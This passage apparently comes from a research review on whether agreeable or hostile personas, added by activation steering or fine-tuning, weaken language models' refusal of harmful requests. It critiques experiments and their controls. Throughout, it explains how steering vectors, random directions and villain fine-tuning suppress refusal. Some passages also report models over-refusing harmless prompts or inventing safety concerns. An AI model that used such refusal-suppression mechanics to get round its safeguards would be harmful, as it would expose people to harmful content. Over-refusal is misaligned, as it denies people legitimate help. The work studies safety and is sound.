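| | Steered | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| | Steered, persona direction erased at the same layer | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| | Steered, persona direction erased slightly later | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| | Steered, random direction erased slightly later | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen | Not steered | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| | Steered | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
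| | Steered, persona direction erased at the same layer | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
| | Steered, persona direction erased slightly later | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| | Steered, random direction erased slightly later | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

Steering almost eliminated refusal in Llama and more than halved it in Qwen. Llama's refusals fell by 96 points but its harmful answers rose by only 41, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would make the rise in harmful answers look more than twice as large as it was.

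Even the 42 per cent figure may be too high. Zhong and Li counted a reply as harmful if Llama Guard marked it unsafe or StrongREJECT scored it above 0.5. They also had GPT-4o rate how much harmful information each reply contained, from 0 to 3, where 1 means general background or warnings. Llama's steered replies averaged 0.61, although some could still have been detailed.

The "degenerate" category is also hard to interpret, because it includes every reply that has no stock refusal phrase and no harmful label. It contains a quarter of the unsteered Qwen model's replies, and that model is unlikely to write gibberish so often. Both steered models also answered all 50 harmless questions coherently. Some of Llama's 56 per cent may therefore be evasive or off-topic rather than incoherent. Zhong and Li cut replies off after roughly a hundred words, so others may have ended before they reached anything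 harmful.

### Computing refusal without expressing it

Zhong and Li conclude that the steered models still compute refusal but fail to express it. They propose that earlier layers detect that a request is harmful and form a refusal signal, which later layers turn into words. They added the compliant vector at a fairly late layer. Erasing the persona direction brought refusal back, which could not have happened if the vector had destroyed the refusal signal.

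The recovery to 96.8 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li erased the direction at the layer where they had just added it. If v is the persona vector and v̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, then

(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v̂)v̂ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The push αv cancels out at any strength, leaving the original activation without its own component along v. The result shows that Llama doesn't need that component to refuse, but with the push cancelled, the model should behave much as it did without steering.

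Erasing the direction slightly later is a better test, because the layers in between have already processed the push. This still restored refusal to 85.9 per cent in Llama and 75.7 per cent in Qwen. Erasing it later still restored refusal to only 49.8 and 38.3 per cent, probably because the push had by then spread beyond a single direction. Zhong and Li also found no recovery when they erased the direction at an earlier layer, but the push had not yet been added at that point.

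Erasing a random direction is a weak control for a similar reason. A random direction is almost at right angles to the compliant vector, so erasing it leaves the push intact. Zhong and Li would have had to add a random direction to find out whether that would also have suppressed refusal.

Their other evidence comes from adding the refusal direction while steering. In Llama, refusals stayed at 2.6 per cent when they added it before the compliant push, but rose to 42.8 per cent when they added it afterwards, and to 65.5 per cent when they added it at two late layers. This fits the idea that the push blocks a signal from earlier layers. But adding the direction early may have just damaged the replies, since these are the replies that Llama Guard marked unsafe although they contained almost no harmful information.

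The late push also limits the conclusion, because the layers before it process the request as usual and can still detect harm. Li and colleagues steered earlier layers of Llama, where a push could disrupt the refusal signal as it forms, so their agreeable and disagreeable personas may have weakened refusal in a different way.

### The overlap with refusal

The compliant vector has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the two directions are too close to perpendicular for the push simply to cancel refusal. But cancellation depends on the length of the push as well as its angle. A push of length L and cosine c changes the activation along the refusal direction by Lc, so a push five times as long as the refusal signal would cancel it at a cosine of −0.2.

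Two vectors with a small cosine can still work through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors by three methods and traced the internal connections that carried each vector's effect. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet their sets of connections overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another. The compliant vector might therefore act through the same connections as the refusal direction.

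### What the compliant persona contains

"Compliant" describes only one part of agreeableness, and here it means giving full answers rather than yielding in a conflict. Zhong and Li's instructions for the opposite persona are to refuse, deflect and treat every question as potentially dangerous.

The resulting vector contrasts answering with refusing, so steering along it predictably reduces refusals. The experiment shows that a general readiness to answer can override refusal, but it does not test the effects of warmth or trust.

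Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar vector even more directly in *Steering Externalities*. They paired 100 harmless instructions with the openings of refusing and complying replies, found the direction that separated the two, and steered towards compliance. Llama-3-8B then gave harmful answers to 38.5 per cent of 400 harmful requests, up from 2 per cent. They used no harmful requests to build the vector, so the model's greater readiness to answer carried over from harmless requests to harmful ones.

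In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts when building the vector. The new vector did less damage to safety and kept the benefit for harmless requests. The effect of a "compliant" vector therefore depends on the examples used to build it as well as the trait it is meant to represent.

Zhong and Li also built eight vectors better suited to testing agreeableness: four for nurturing, supportive, patient and diplomatic personas, and four for their opposites, evil, callous, hostile and arrogant. Steering with these changed hostility and emotional attunement in the expected directions, and opposite traits had roughly mirror-image effects. But they used only the compliant vector in the experiments on harmful requests. Running the other eight on the same requests would come much closer to comparing the obliging and defiant routes.

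### Random and harmless directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, ran the missing control by steering models in 1,000 random directions. They gave the models 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models had all refused. Harmful compliance rose to an average of 4.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. They counted incoherent replies as safe and chose steering strengths that did little damage to general knowledge, so broken text doesn't explain the rise.

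A random vector represents no personality, so disturbance alone can weaken refusal. But 4.6 per cent is far below the 42 per cent that Zhong and Li found with the compliant vector in the same Llama model. The two experiments used different requests, strengths and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues also found, in tests on a single request, that random vectors had much less effect in later layers. A random vector at Zhong and Li's late layer would therefore have been unlikely to nearly eliminate refusal.

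Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features, which are directions that a separate network had linked to recognisable concepts. The average compliance rate was again 4.6 per cent, but 817 of the features led the model to comply with at least one request it had refused. The most effective feature, which represents modal verbs such as "might", led it to comply with 35 of the 100 requests. The harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so checking their cosine similarity to it would not have identified them in advance.

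This variation means that a single control vector isn't enough, because it might happen to be unusually harmless or unusually dangerous. Suppose a researcher tests n random vectors and b of them do at least as much damage as the agreeable vector. The probability of a result that extreme, if the agreeable vector were just another random one, is

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

With 99 random vectors, none of them as damaging as the agreeable one, p would be 0.01.

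Random vectors are also an imperfect comparison for meaningful ones. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, as the forum post *Rogue Scalpel* explains, so two vectors of equal length may not disturb a model equally. Meaningful vectors unrelated to personality are a useful second control. Xiong and colleagues built one that made models answer in JSON, a data format, and this vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

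They suggest that both the JSON and compliant vectors make a model less likely to begin with a refusal, and that the model then tends to continue as it started. The steered and unsteered models differed most in their predictions for the first few words, which supports this explanation. Even a harmless vector may therefore weaken refusal by changing how a response begins, rather than by disturbing the model generally.

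Xiong and colleagues' results also complicate one possible test of the obliging route, which treats a weakened representation of harm as a sign of misplaced trust. In a two-dimensional map of Llama's activations, the compliant vector moved 60.8 per cent of harmful requests to the harmless side. But the JSON vector moved 58.2 per cent, and a data format has nothing to do with trust. These percentages are rough because two-dimensional maps distort distances.

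A trait's name does not reliably predict how steering towards it will affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones. Steering towards self-awareness had the opposite effect, and in one Qwen model it alone raised the attack success rate from 4 to 42 per cent. A disagreeable vector could likewise look safe because it made a model refuse almost everything.

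The best evidence that a steering vector's direction matters, and not just its size, comes from Li and Kasneci. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 9.0 to 26.8 per cent, and removing the single harmful direction from each vector lowered it to 7.5 per cent. The corrected vectors kept most of their intended effect, so they should still have raised the rate considerably if any steering that changed behaviour weakened refusal. The corrected rate is slightly below the unsteered one, so the correction may also have strengthened refusal.

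### Distance from the default assistant

Steering may also weaken refusal by moving the model away from the default assistant persona that developers trained to refuse. If distance from the default were all that mattered, agreeable and disagreeable personas equally far from it would be equally unsafe.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues propose an "assistant axis", the direction that separates a model's activations as the default assistant from its activations when it plays other characters. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi describe the default as resistant to drift and find a similar pattern across 53 traits in two open models. Steering hardly changed the traits that the models already showed, while sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration increased most. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores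 close to the maximum has little room to rise.

Zeng and colleagues' results on conversations with a therapist bear more directly on agreeableness. Both models showed empathy and trustworthiness by default, while steering could bring out premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy. The default persona thus seems moderately agreeable. Steering a model towards extreme eagerness to please would also move it away from that default, so the obliging and default-persona explanations would both predict weaker refusal. Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly the models expressed each trait, but didn't test whether this changed how they responded to harmful requests.

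Zhong and Li's measurements don't fit the simplest version of the default-persona explanation. Their compliant vector had a cosine of +0.10 with the assistant axis in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen. Steering with it therefore moved the models slightly towards the default assistant, yet the models refused much less.

Distance from the default may contribute to the damage, but it can't replace the direction of the push as an explanation. A vector with a cosine of 0.10 with the assistant axis has 99 per cent of its squared length at right angles to it (1 − 0.10² = 0.99), so it could move a model's activations away from their usual range without making the model less like an assistant on this measure. Random vectors do that too, but do much less damage. If distance alone explained the damage, steering either way along a vector would be harmful, whereas Li, Fastowski and colleagues found roughly opposite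 effects.

### One vector under two characters

The effect of a vector also depends on the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues recorded which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B chose and built a vector that predicted its choices. The model's activations scored higher along this vector for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it had no persona, but the order reversed when a prompt described an evil character.

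Steering along the vector made the evil character more evil. It did not measurably increase evil behaviour in the ordinary assistant, but it raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. Incoherent replies stayed at or below 4 per cent, so most of the increase was probably real compliance.

The steered assistant became much more compliant without becoming more malicious in tone, which weakens the case for treating harmful compliance as a sign of a defiant character. The result isn't clear evidence that harmful compliance comes from an obliging character either, because the assistant sometimes rejected tasks as beneath it. The vector may raise the value the model places on a task without making the model kind or cruel.

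Steering in the opposite direction made the assistant refuse some harmless requests and invent safety concerns. The effect on refusal therefore depended on the direction of steering, which would not be expected from a general disturbance. A random vector of equal length had no effect on which tasks the model chose, but this control did not cover harmful requests. The same steering method failed to control choices in the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, so these findings may not carry over to other models.

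An agreeable vector could likewise affect the default assistant and a villain persona differently. Disagreeable traits may also be harder to test. When Zeng and colleagues tried to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the examples they needed, so they had to take a vector from a fine-tuned copy. A study that dropped such traits would leave out some of the strongest forms of disregard for harm.

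### Controls for a fair comparison

All five studies below include an unsteered model, but they differ on the other controls needed to compare agreeable and disagreeable pushes.

| Study | Opposite pushes | Random pushes | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li | Towards compliance only | Erased random directions but added none | Mixed with other replies that were neither refusals nor harmful |
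| Korznikov and colleagues | No trait pairs | 1,000 directions | Counted as safe |
| Xiong and colleagues | Towards compliance or JSON only | None | No separate count |
| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Yes | None | Separate category |
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* | Yes | For task choice only | Separate measure |

A fair test would steer the same model towards both ends of agreeableness, then in many random directions, with vectors of equal length at the same layers. Let A and D be the rates of usable harmful answers under the agreeable and disagreeable pushes, R the average rate under random pushes, and N the rate with no push. The agreeable rate then splits into four parts:

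A = N + (R − N) + [(A + D)/2 − R] + (A − D)/2

R − N is the effect of a random disturbance. The bracketed term is the shared shift, now measured from the random pushes instead of the neutral rate. The last term is the directional shift, which is positive if agreeableness does more damage. Repeating the test with vectors for unrelated traits would show whether the shared shift is specific to agreeableness.

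The comparison also needs separate counts of refusals and incoherent replies. Suppose both pushes lead to 40 per cent harmful answers, but the agreeable push leads to 40 per cent refusals and 20 per cent incoherent text, while the disagreeable push leads to 10 per cent refusals and 50 per cent incoherent text. Counting only harmful answers would miss that the disagreeable push suppressed refusal more and damaged the model's writing more. A weaker disagreeable push might leave the writing intact and produce more harmful answers, so researchers should compare the two at several strengths.

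## Fine-tuning models to be warm or agreeable

Fine-tuning a model to sound warm makes it less accurate and more likely to endorse a user's mistakes, but in a study of five models it hardly changed how often they refused plainly harmful requests. Other kinds of training data have changed refusal rates much more, raising them in some cases and lowering them in others. The effect seems to depend on what the training examples teach a model to do when pleasing the user would be a mistake.

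### Warmth and false beliefs

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, reassurance and "validating" the user's feelings, so the models learned approval as well as a friendly tone.

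The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Qwen-32b's accuracy with a user who was both sad and mistaken fell from 76.8 to 49.3 per cent after warm training.

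To test whether extra training of any kind would have caused this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and Llama-70b improved. Warmth therefore seems to be responsible, although the two styles may differ in other ways. Asking for warmth in a prompt had less consistent effects. On plain questions, it lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by about 4 points and raised Llama-70b's by about as much.

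These results support the first half of the obliging route, that a disposition to please makes a model defer to the user. They are stronger evidence than the results from prompted personas, because even agreeable personas often agreed with users less than the same model did without a persona.

### Refusal in warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that deference led to harmful compliance. They gave the original and warm models requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and measured how often each refused.

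| Model | Original: refused (%) | Warm: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-32b | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama-70b | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama-8b | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5 | 52.1 |

The largest change was a fall of 1.9 points in Llama-70b, which is within the margin of error. Mistral-Small barely changed, although it refused only about half of the requests and so had room to move in either direction. The scoring was also reasonably reliable, as GPT-4o, which judged whether each reply began to answer or showed willingness to, agreed with each of two human raters on 91.9 per cent of a sample.

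Ibrahim and colleagues sampled six types of reply equally for the training data. They included refusals as one type because leaving them out might have taught the models not to refuse. The warm models were therefore trained on friendly refusals, which a company training a companion chatbot on affectionate small talk might not think to include.

The AdvBench test also left out the conditions in which warm models were least accurate, since none of the requests came with a sad story or an appeal to friendship. A warm model might refuse a bare request for a fraudulent letter but write one for a user who described losing his job. The published AdvBench results don't cover the cold models either, so they can't show whether warm and cold training affect refusal differently.

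Warm training may change milder forms of declining. Llama-70b used stock phrases such as "I cannot" in 633 replies to medical questions before fine-tuning, 50 after warm training and 710 after cold training. But Mistral-Small used such phrases more often after warm training, and a warm model may decline without using any of the listed phrases.

### Empathy data and disagreeable users

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* is less reassuring about ordinary empathy data. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four small open models on 1,431 conversations from each of four sources and gave them 300 harmful requests in ten categories. Two of the sources, EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, are widely used collections of sympathetic conversation. The third follows an earlier method for preparing empathetic data, and the fourth consists of conversations in which, according to Cheung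 and Yang, the user is low in agreeableness. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | SmolLM3-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| ESConv | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Earlier empathy method | 78.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| Disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

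In the last row the user is disagreeable and the assistant is meant to stay warm, so a lower rate of harmful compliance doesn't mean that a disagreeable assistant is safer.

The data comes from a collection that Tang, Yang and Abbasi (2025) built in *PersonaFuse* to teach a model which traits to express in its own replies. A conversation labelled low in agreeableness could therefore contain a less agreeable assistant as well as a less agreeable user. Cheung and Yang acknowledge that this experiment can't separate the user's contribution from the assistant's.

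Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues raised harmful compliance in three of the four models, nearly doubling it in Qwen. But fine-tuning on ESConv lowered it in Mistral by 15 points, almost as much as the disagreeable users did. So training on sympathetic conversations doesn't always weaken refusal, even when the data wasn't prepared with safety in mind.

Training on conversations with disagreeable users lowered the rate in all four models, but by only twelve requests out of 300 in Qwen and seven in SmolLM. Without extra training, Qwen's rate was 40.0 and 40.3 per cent in two of the paper's experiments and 51.0 per cent in another, a difference larger than its 4-point improvement.

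Llama's compliance fell by 43 points, which is far too much to be noise, but the conversations probably taught it to refuse rather than preserving refusals it had already learned. Before this fine-tuning, it complied with 94.3 per cent of requests, whereas the Llama-8b that Ibrahim and colleagues tested refused nearly all of AdvBench. Cheung and Yang describe their Llama as having minimal safety training and don't give it the "Instruct" label that Meta uses for the chat version, so they probably used the version that Meta had not yet trained to refuse. Fraud was among the categories that improved least, according to a breakdown that the paper appears to assign to the wrong experiment. Llama still complied with 66.7 per cent of fraud requests, compared with 90.0 per cent after training on EmpatheticDialogues.

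Cheung and Yang had also chosen the trait in a pilot on the same Llama model and benchmark. They fine-tuned the model on ten sets of conversations, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and picked the set with the lowest attack success rate. The best of ten noisy results tends to look better than it is, so the other three models provide the fairer test, as Cheung and Yang point out.

### Rewriting each side of the conversation

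A second experiment controls the source material better. Cheung and Yang took conversations from the same public ChatGPT collection that Ibrahim and colleagues used and had GPT-4o rewrite one or both sides. They told GPT-4o to make the user's side sceptical, direct and resistant to social pressure while keeping the request the same. The table shows what they rewrote and the resulting attack success rates.

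| User's messages | Assistant's replies | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | SmolLM3-3B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | No extra training | 40.3 | 60.7 | 38.0 | 95.7 |
| Unchanged | Warm | 49.0 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| Disagreeable | Unchanged | 35.7 | 32.3 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| Disagreeable | Warm and calming | 41.3 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 27.7 |

Rewriting both sides gave lower rates than warmth alone in all four models, but only the difference in Llama was statistically significant after correction for testing four models. The two-sided version was slightly less safe than no extra training in Qwen and SmolLM.

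The most informative version changed only the user's messages. It had the lowest rate in every model except Mistral. Making the assistant warm as well raised the rate in three of the models, as the obliging route predicts, and SmolLM's rose from 18.0 to 42.3 per cent. Cheung and Yang argue that the disagreeable user breaks a link between warmth and compliance in the training data, and that the calming replies then restore the warmth but not the link.

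The design can't establish this, because no model was trained on the original conversations. The user-only version kept ChatGPT's own replies, which came from a model trained to refuse. Those replies could have made the models safer whatever the user's tone. GPT-4o was also instructed to refuse harmful requests when necessary and avoid agreeing with unsafe framing when it wrote the calming replies, but not when it wrote the generically warm ones. The two-sided version may have done better because of those instructions, and the user's rudeness may have added little.

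Cheung and Yang's scoring is also weak because it relied on keyword matching. This method misses harmful replies that apologise and then help, and it counts friendly refusals as harmful when they use unusual words. It therefore makes training data that keeps ChatGPT's standard phrases look safer than data that replaces them with the language of a close friend. A model trained on EmpatheticDialogues might likewise reply, "Oh no, why would you want to do that?" and be counted as complying.

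The published examples suggest that some of the safer replies evade the question rather than refuse it as harmful. When asked how to torture someone, the model trained on both rewritten sides apologised, claimed not to understand the question and offered to help if the user explained more. In a longer conversation that built up to a request for attack code, it opened all five replies with the same sentence introducing the software, even when the question was harmless.

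Results on a separate set of 265 prompts, many of them disguised attacks, are mixed. In Qwen, generic warmth cut the rate of harmful responses from 78.5 to 32.1 per cent, while the two-sided version cut it to 37.7 per cent. The two-sided version did better than generic warmth in the other three models. It also did better in all four models when Cheung and Yang repeated the experiment with mental-health conversations, although both versions left Qwen more compliant with the 300 direct requests than it had been without extra training.

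### The angle between warmth and compliance

Cheung and Yang also looked for a link between warmth and compliance inside the models. They built one direction from emotionally supportive and neutral conversations, and another from harmful requests that Llama had answered or refused. If the two directions point the same way, making a model warmer should also make it more compliant. The table gives the average absolute cosine between them.

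| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.846 |
| Warm replies only | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Both sides rewritten | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.026 |

The two-sided version has the smaller cosine in three of the four models, but the differences are tiny. In Llama, the angles are 88.5 and 88.3 degrees. Two random directions in a space as large as Llama's would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the directions were close to unrelated after training in both versions.

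The changes also run against the proposed explanation, under which a weaker link between warmth and compliance should make a model safer. Fine-tuning for generic warmth more than halved the cosine between the two in SmolLM but raised the model's attack success rate by almost 14 points. The results for Qwen were similar. Cheung and Yang call the analysis exploratory, and it gives their explanation little support.

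### Rejecting unkind self-descriptions

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk and colleagues used a very different method, training a model on 66 personality questionnaire statements related to agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. By default, all the statements describe the undesirable end of a trait, as in "I take advantage of others" or "I leave things unfinished". The model learns to answer each one with "I do not agree with this statement".

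The training is adversarial, which means that the model has to give the right answer while something pushes it towards the wrong one. For each statement x, with correct answer y, an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the model's activations f(x) that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make that answer likely again:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all δ no longer than ε, of loss(f(x) + δ, y)

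Here ε limits the size of the perturbation. The idea is that a model that still rejects "I insult people" under this perturbation will also be harder to shift from its usual character with prompts.

Training took minutes and involved no harmful requests. It brought the attack success rate in Qwen3-8B close to zero, both for plain requests and for requests disguised by five automated methods, while scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up. It worked less well in Mistral-7B, where the rate for plain requests fell from 79 to 33 per cent after a shorter run with the same settings. The rate for two kinds of disguised request fell to 1 per cent in that model, which is odd because a disguise is meant to make a request more likely to succeed. The trained model may have been reacting to the strange appearance of those prompts.

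A model can also reach zero by refusing everything, so Merzouk and colleagues tested 1,000 harmless prompts that look alarming, such as questions about cybersecurity or crime fiction. Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent of them before personality training and 66 per cent afterwards, so the number it answered fell by more than a quarter. A comparison model, adversarially trained on thousands of harmful requests, refused 99 per cent. The personality-trained model was much less indiscriminate, but part of the training's effect does seem to be a general reluctance to answer.

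### Which statements matter

Merzouk and colleagues repeated the training with only desirable statements, with mixtures of both kinds, with reversed answers, with randomly shuffled answers, and with traits that have no obvious connection to safety, such as artistic interests. They also used all 3,767 statements in the source collection.

Most of these versions could eventually reach a low attack success rate, including the one that trained the model to agree with "I insult people" and reject "I love to help others". But when Merzouk and colleagues compared versions at an attack success rate of 5 per cent or less, the default version scored at least 19 per cent better on general knowledge than any of the others. A low attack success rate alone is poor evidence that a model has become kind, because enough adversarial training on almost any personality statements may stop it from answering.

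No version used agreeableness alone. The default combines it with two other traits, so the results can't show how much of the benefit comes from rejecting cruelty rather than carelessness or moodiness. Even among the agreeableness statements, rejecting "I take advantage of others" should protect a victim, but rejecting "I contradict others" might make a model slower to challenge the user.

### Whether disagreement itself teaches refusal

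Every default example has the same answer, so the model could learn to disagree regardless of what the statement is. Disagreeing with a sentence also resembles declining a request. The training might work by teaching a general habit of rejection, which would explain the extra refusals of harmless prompts.

The other versions provide some evidence that a rejecting sentence isn't essential for improving safety. Training on desirable statements, with "I agree with this statement" as the answer, also reduced attack success, though it harmed general knowledge more.

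Better evidence comes from an earlier paper on the same method, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to agree with 45 desirable statements and disagree with 21 undesirable ones about malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They then reversed the answers, so the model practised "I do not agree" on 45 statements instead of 21. The reversed version was less safe than the untrained model against most attacks, which suggests that practising the sentence does not teach refusal by itself. One attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time against the reversed version, 26 per cent against the untrained model and 6 per cent against the normal version.

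However, the reversed version also learned to endorse malice, which could have outweighed any protection from the sentence. The normal version was overcautious and refused 97.3 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on a model trained on harmful requests, which refused 99.6 per cent, but both models refused almost all of the prompts.

The training instructions may also have taught the model to refuse, because they allowed it to decline to answer a statement that conflicted with its values and gave it a sentence for doing so. When Merzouk and colleagues removed this permission and retrained Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was still only 4 per cent. They have not compared the direction for disagreeing with a statement to the refusal direction, a comparison they name as the next step. A simpler test would pair kind, unkind and irrelevant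 statements with the same reply, "I do not agree". If all three made the model equally safe for the same loss of ability, the safety gain would come from the reply, regardless of the statement it was paired with.

### Training agreeableness directly

The forum post *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the main question, because it trains the assistant itself towards each end of agreeableness. A larger model wrote pairs of replies, one from each end of a trait, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained to prefer one over the other. Further training on Llama's own reflections and conversations strengthened the character. The experiment repeated this for both ends of all five traits and added a control model trained not to vary on any of them.

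Making Llama less agreeable raised its compliance with harmful requests. Making it more agreeable reduced its compliance with a separate set of disguised harmful requests, but also made it refuse more harmless ones. The defiant route predicts this pattern, which also matches the usual result with prompted personas. The definition of agreeableness included altruism as well as trust and compliance, and in this model altruism seems to have had a stronger effect than the tendency to yield.

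Combining high agreeableness with high conscientiousness kept the reduction in harmful compliance and only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. However, the control model's training also changed how often it wrongly apologised after a user's mistaken objection, by almost as much as the agreeable training did. Some of the effects may therefore come from the training procedure itself. The results on harmful requests also come from a single small model.

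### Validation, limits and concern for others

The findings of these studies can be compatible if "warm" and "agreeable" training teach different things. In the data from Ibrahim and colleagues, warmth means validating the user. The conversations seldom involve anyone else to protect, so a model gets plenty of practice attending to the user's feelings and little weighing them against another person's safety. This makes the model more sycophantic. A model can keep refusing harmful requests if its training data also contains refusals, but one trained on sympathy alone may lose this behavior, as Qwen and Mistral seemed to after training on EmpatheticDialogues.

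Cheung and Yang's calming assistant is warm but doesn't give in to the user, so in terms of the facets it is kind but low in compliance. The statements that Merzouk and colleagues used mention taking advantage of "others", which includes people outside the conversation. The agreeable model in *Persona Cartography* learned altruism along with trust. All three kinds of training gave the models some reason to refuse harmful requests, and all three reduced harmful compliance in at least some models.

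A less psychological explanation fits much of the same evidence. Refusal may depend mainly on how many refusals the training data contains, whatever the data's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals and saw almost no change, while the user-only rewriting kept ChatGPT's original replies and produced some of the lowest rates of harmful compliance. The number of refusals can't explain the results of the questionnaire training, which included no harmful requests to refuse, or the fall in Mistral's rate after training on ESConv. But it could explain most of the difference between generic warmth and warmth with limits.

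Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of a model on two sets of conversations that are equally warm and contain the same number of refusals. In one set, the assistant would always take the user's side against an absent person, such as a former partner or an elderly neighbour. In the other, it would also consider that person's interests. Any difference in harmful compliance would then have to come from whose interests the model had learned to consider.

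## Fine-tuning models on hostile or rule-breaking characters

Fine-tuning a model to play a villain can make it refuse far fewer harmful requests, which is the strongest evidence from training that a defiant persona can lead to harmful compliance. But training can also make a model broadly hostile while it still refuses harmful requests, and a model trained to grant every request does not necessarily become hostile. Hostility and harmful compliance are therefore partly separate results of training, and the effect on compliance seems to depend on the kind of disagreeableness in the training data.

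### Rudeness, indifference and rule rejection

"Disagreeable" covers three traits here. Rudeness is hostility towards the person in the conversation. Indifference to harm is not caring about anyone a reply might hurt. Rule rejection is ignoring prohibitions or enjoying breaking them. In Big Five terms, these are roughly low politeness, low compassion and low conscientiousness.

If a user asked for a letter to defraud an elderly neighbour, a model that was only rude might insult the user and refuse. A model that was indifferent to the neighbour's welfare would have one less reason to refuse, but could still do so because a rule forbids fraud. A model that rejected rules could still refuse out of concern for the neighbour. Fictional villains tend to be rude, indifferent to others and dismissive of rules, so researchers can't tell from training on villains which of these traits weakens refusal.

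### Villains and heroes

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a different character from RoleBench, a collection of answers written in character. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the copies refused 74.8 per cent on average. In one example, the model used the playful tone of Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify harmful actions, so a character doesn't have to be a villain to weaken refusal.

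The researchers looked more closely at ten characters: four mostly positive, four mostly negative and two mixed. The table gives the refusal rates they highlight.

| Model | Character | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger | Cruel killer from a horror film series | 23.5 |
| Gaston | Vain and selfish hunter from *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7 |
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | 88.9 |
| Queen Catherine | Shrewd but compassionate ruler | 94.0 |

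These rates probably come from BeaverTails, a second set of harmful requests, because its 1,000-request sample is the only one of the three test sets that fits such round figures. On that set, the original model refused 91.4 per cent of requests, and the models trained on the ten characters averaged 69.3 per cent. If the rates do come from BeaverTails, training on Queen Catherine did not lower the refusal rate, and the six characters missing from the table averaged about 74 per cent.

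Fine-tuning on the villains clearly did more damage than fine-tuning on the admirable characters, as the defiant route predicts. But the comparison is closer to good against evil than to high against low agreeableness, because admirable characters are not necessarily agreeable. Zhao and colleagues describe Queen Catherine as formidable and politically sharp, and Hawking mainly as brilliant and persevering.

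The scoring also overstates how much the villains helped, because GPT-4o judged only whether each reply explicitly rejected the question. In a published example, the Gaston model responds to a question about poisoning a relative by laughing and boasting about his drinking, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the user.

The drop in refusals also varied between models. Training on the same ten characters lowered the average refusal rate on AdvBench by 22 points in Llama, 11 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-2-9B.

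### The price of a convincing villain

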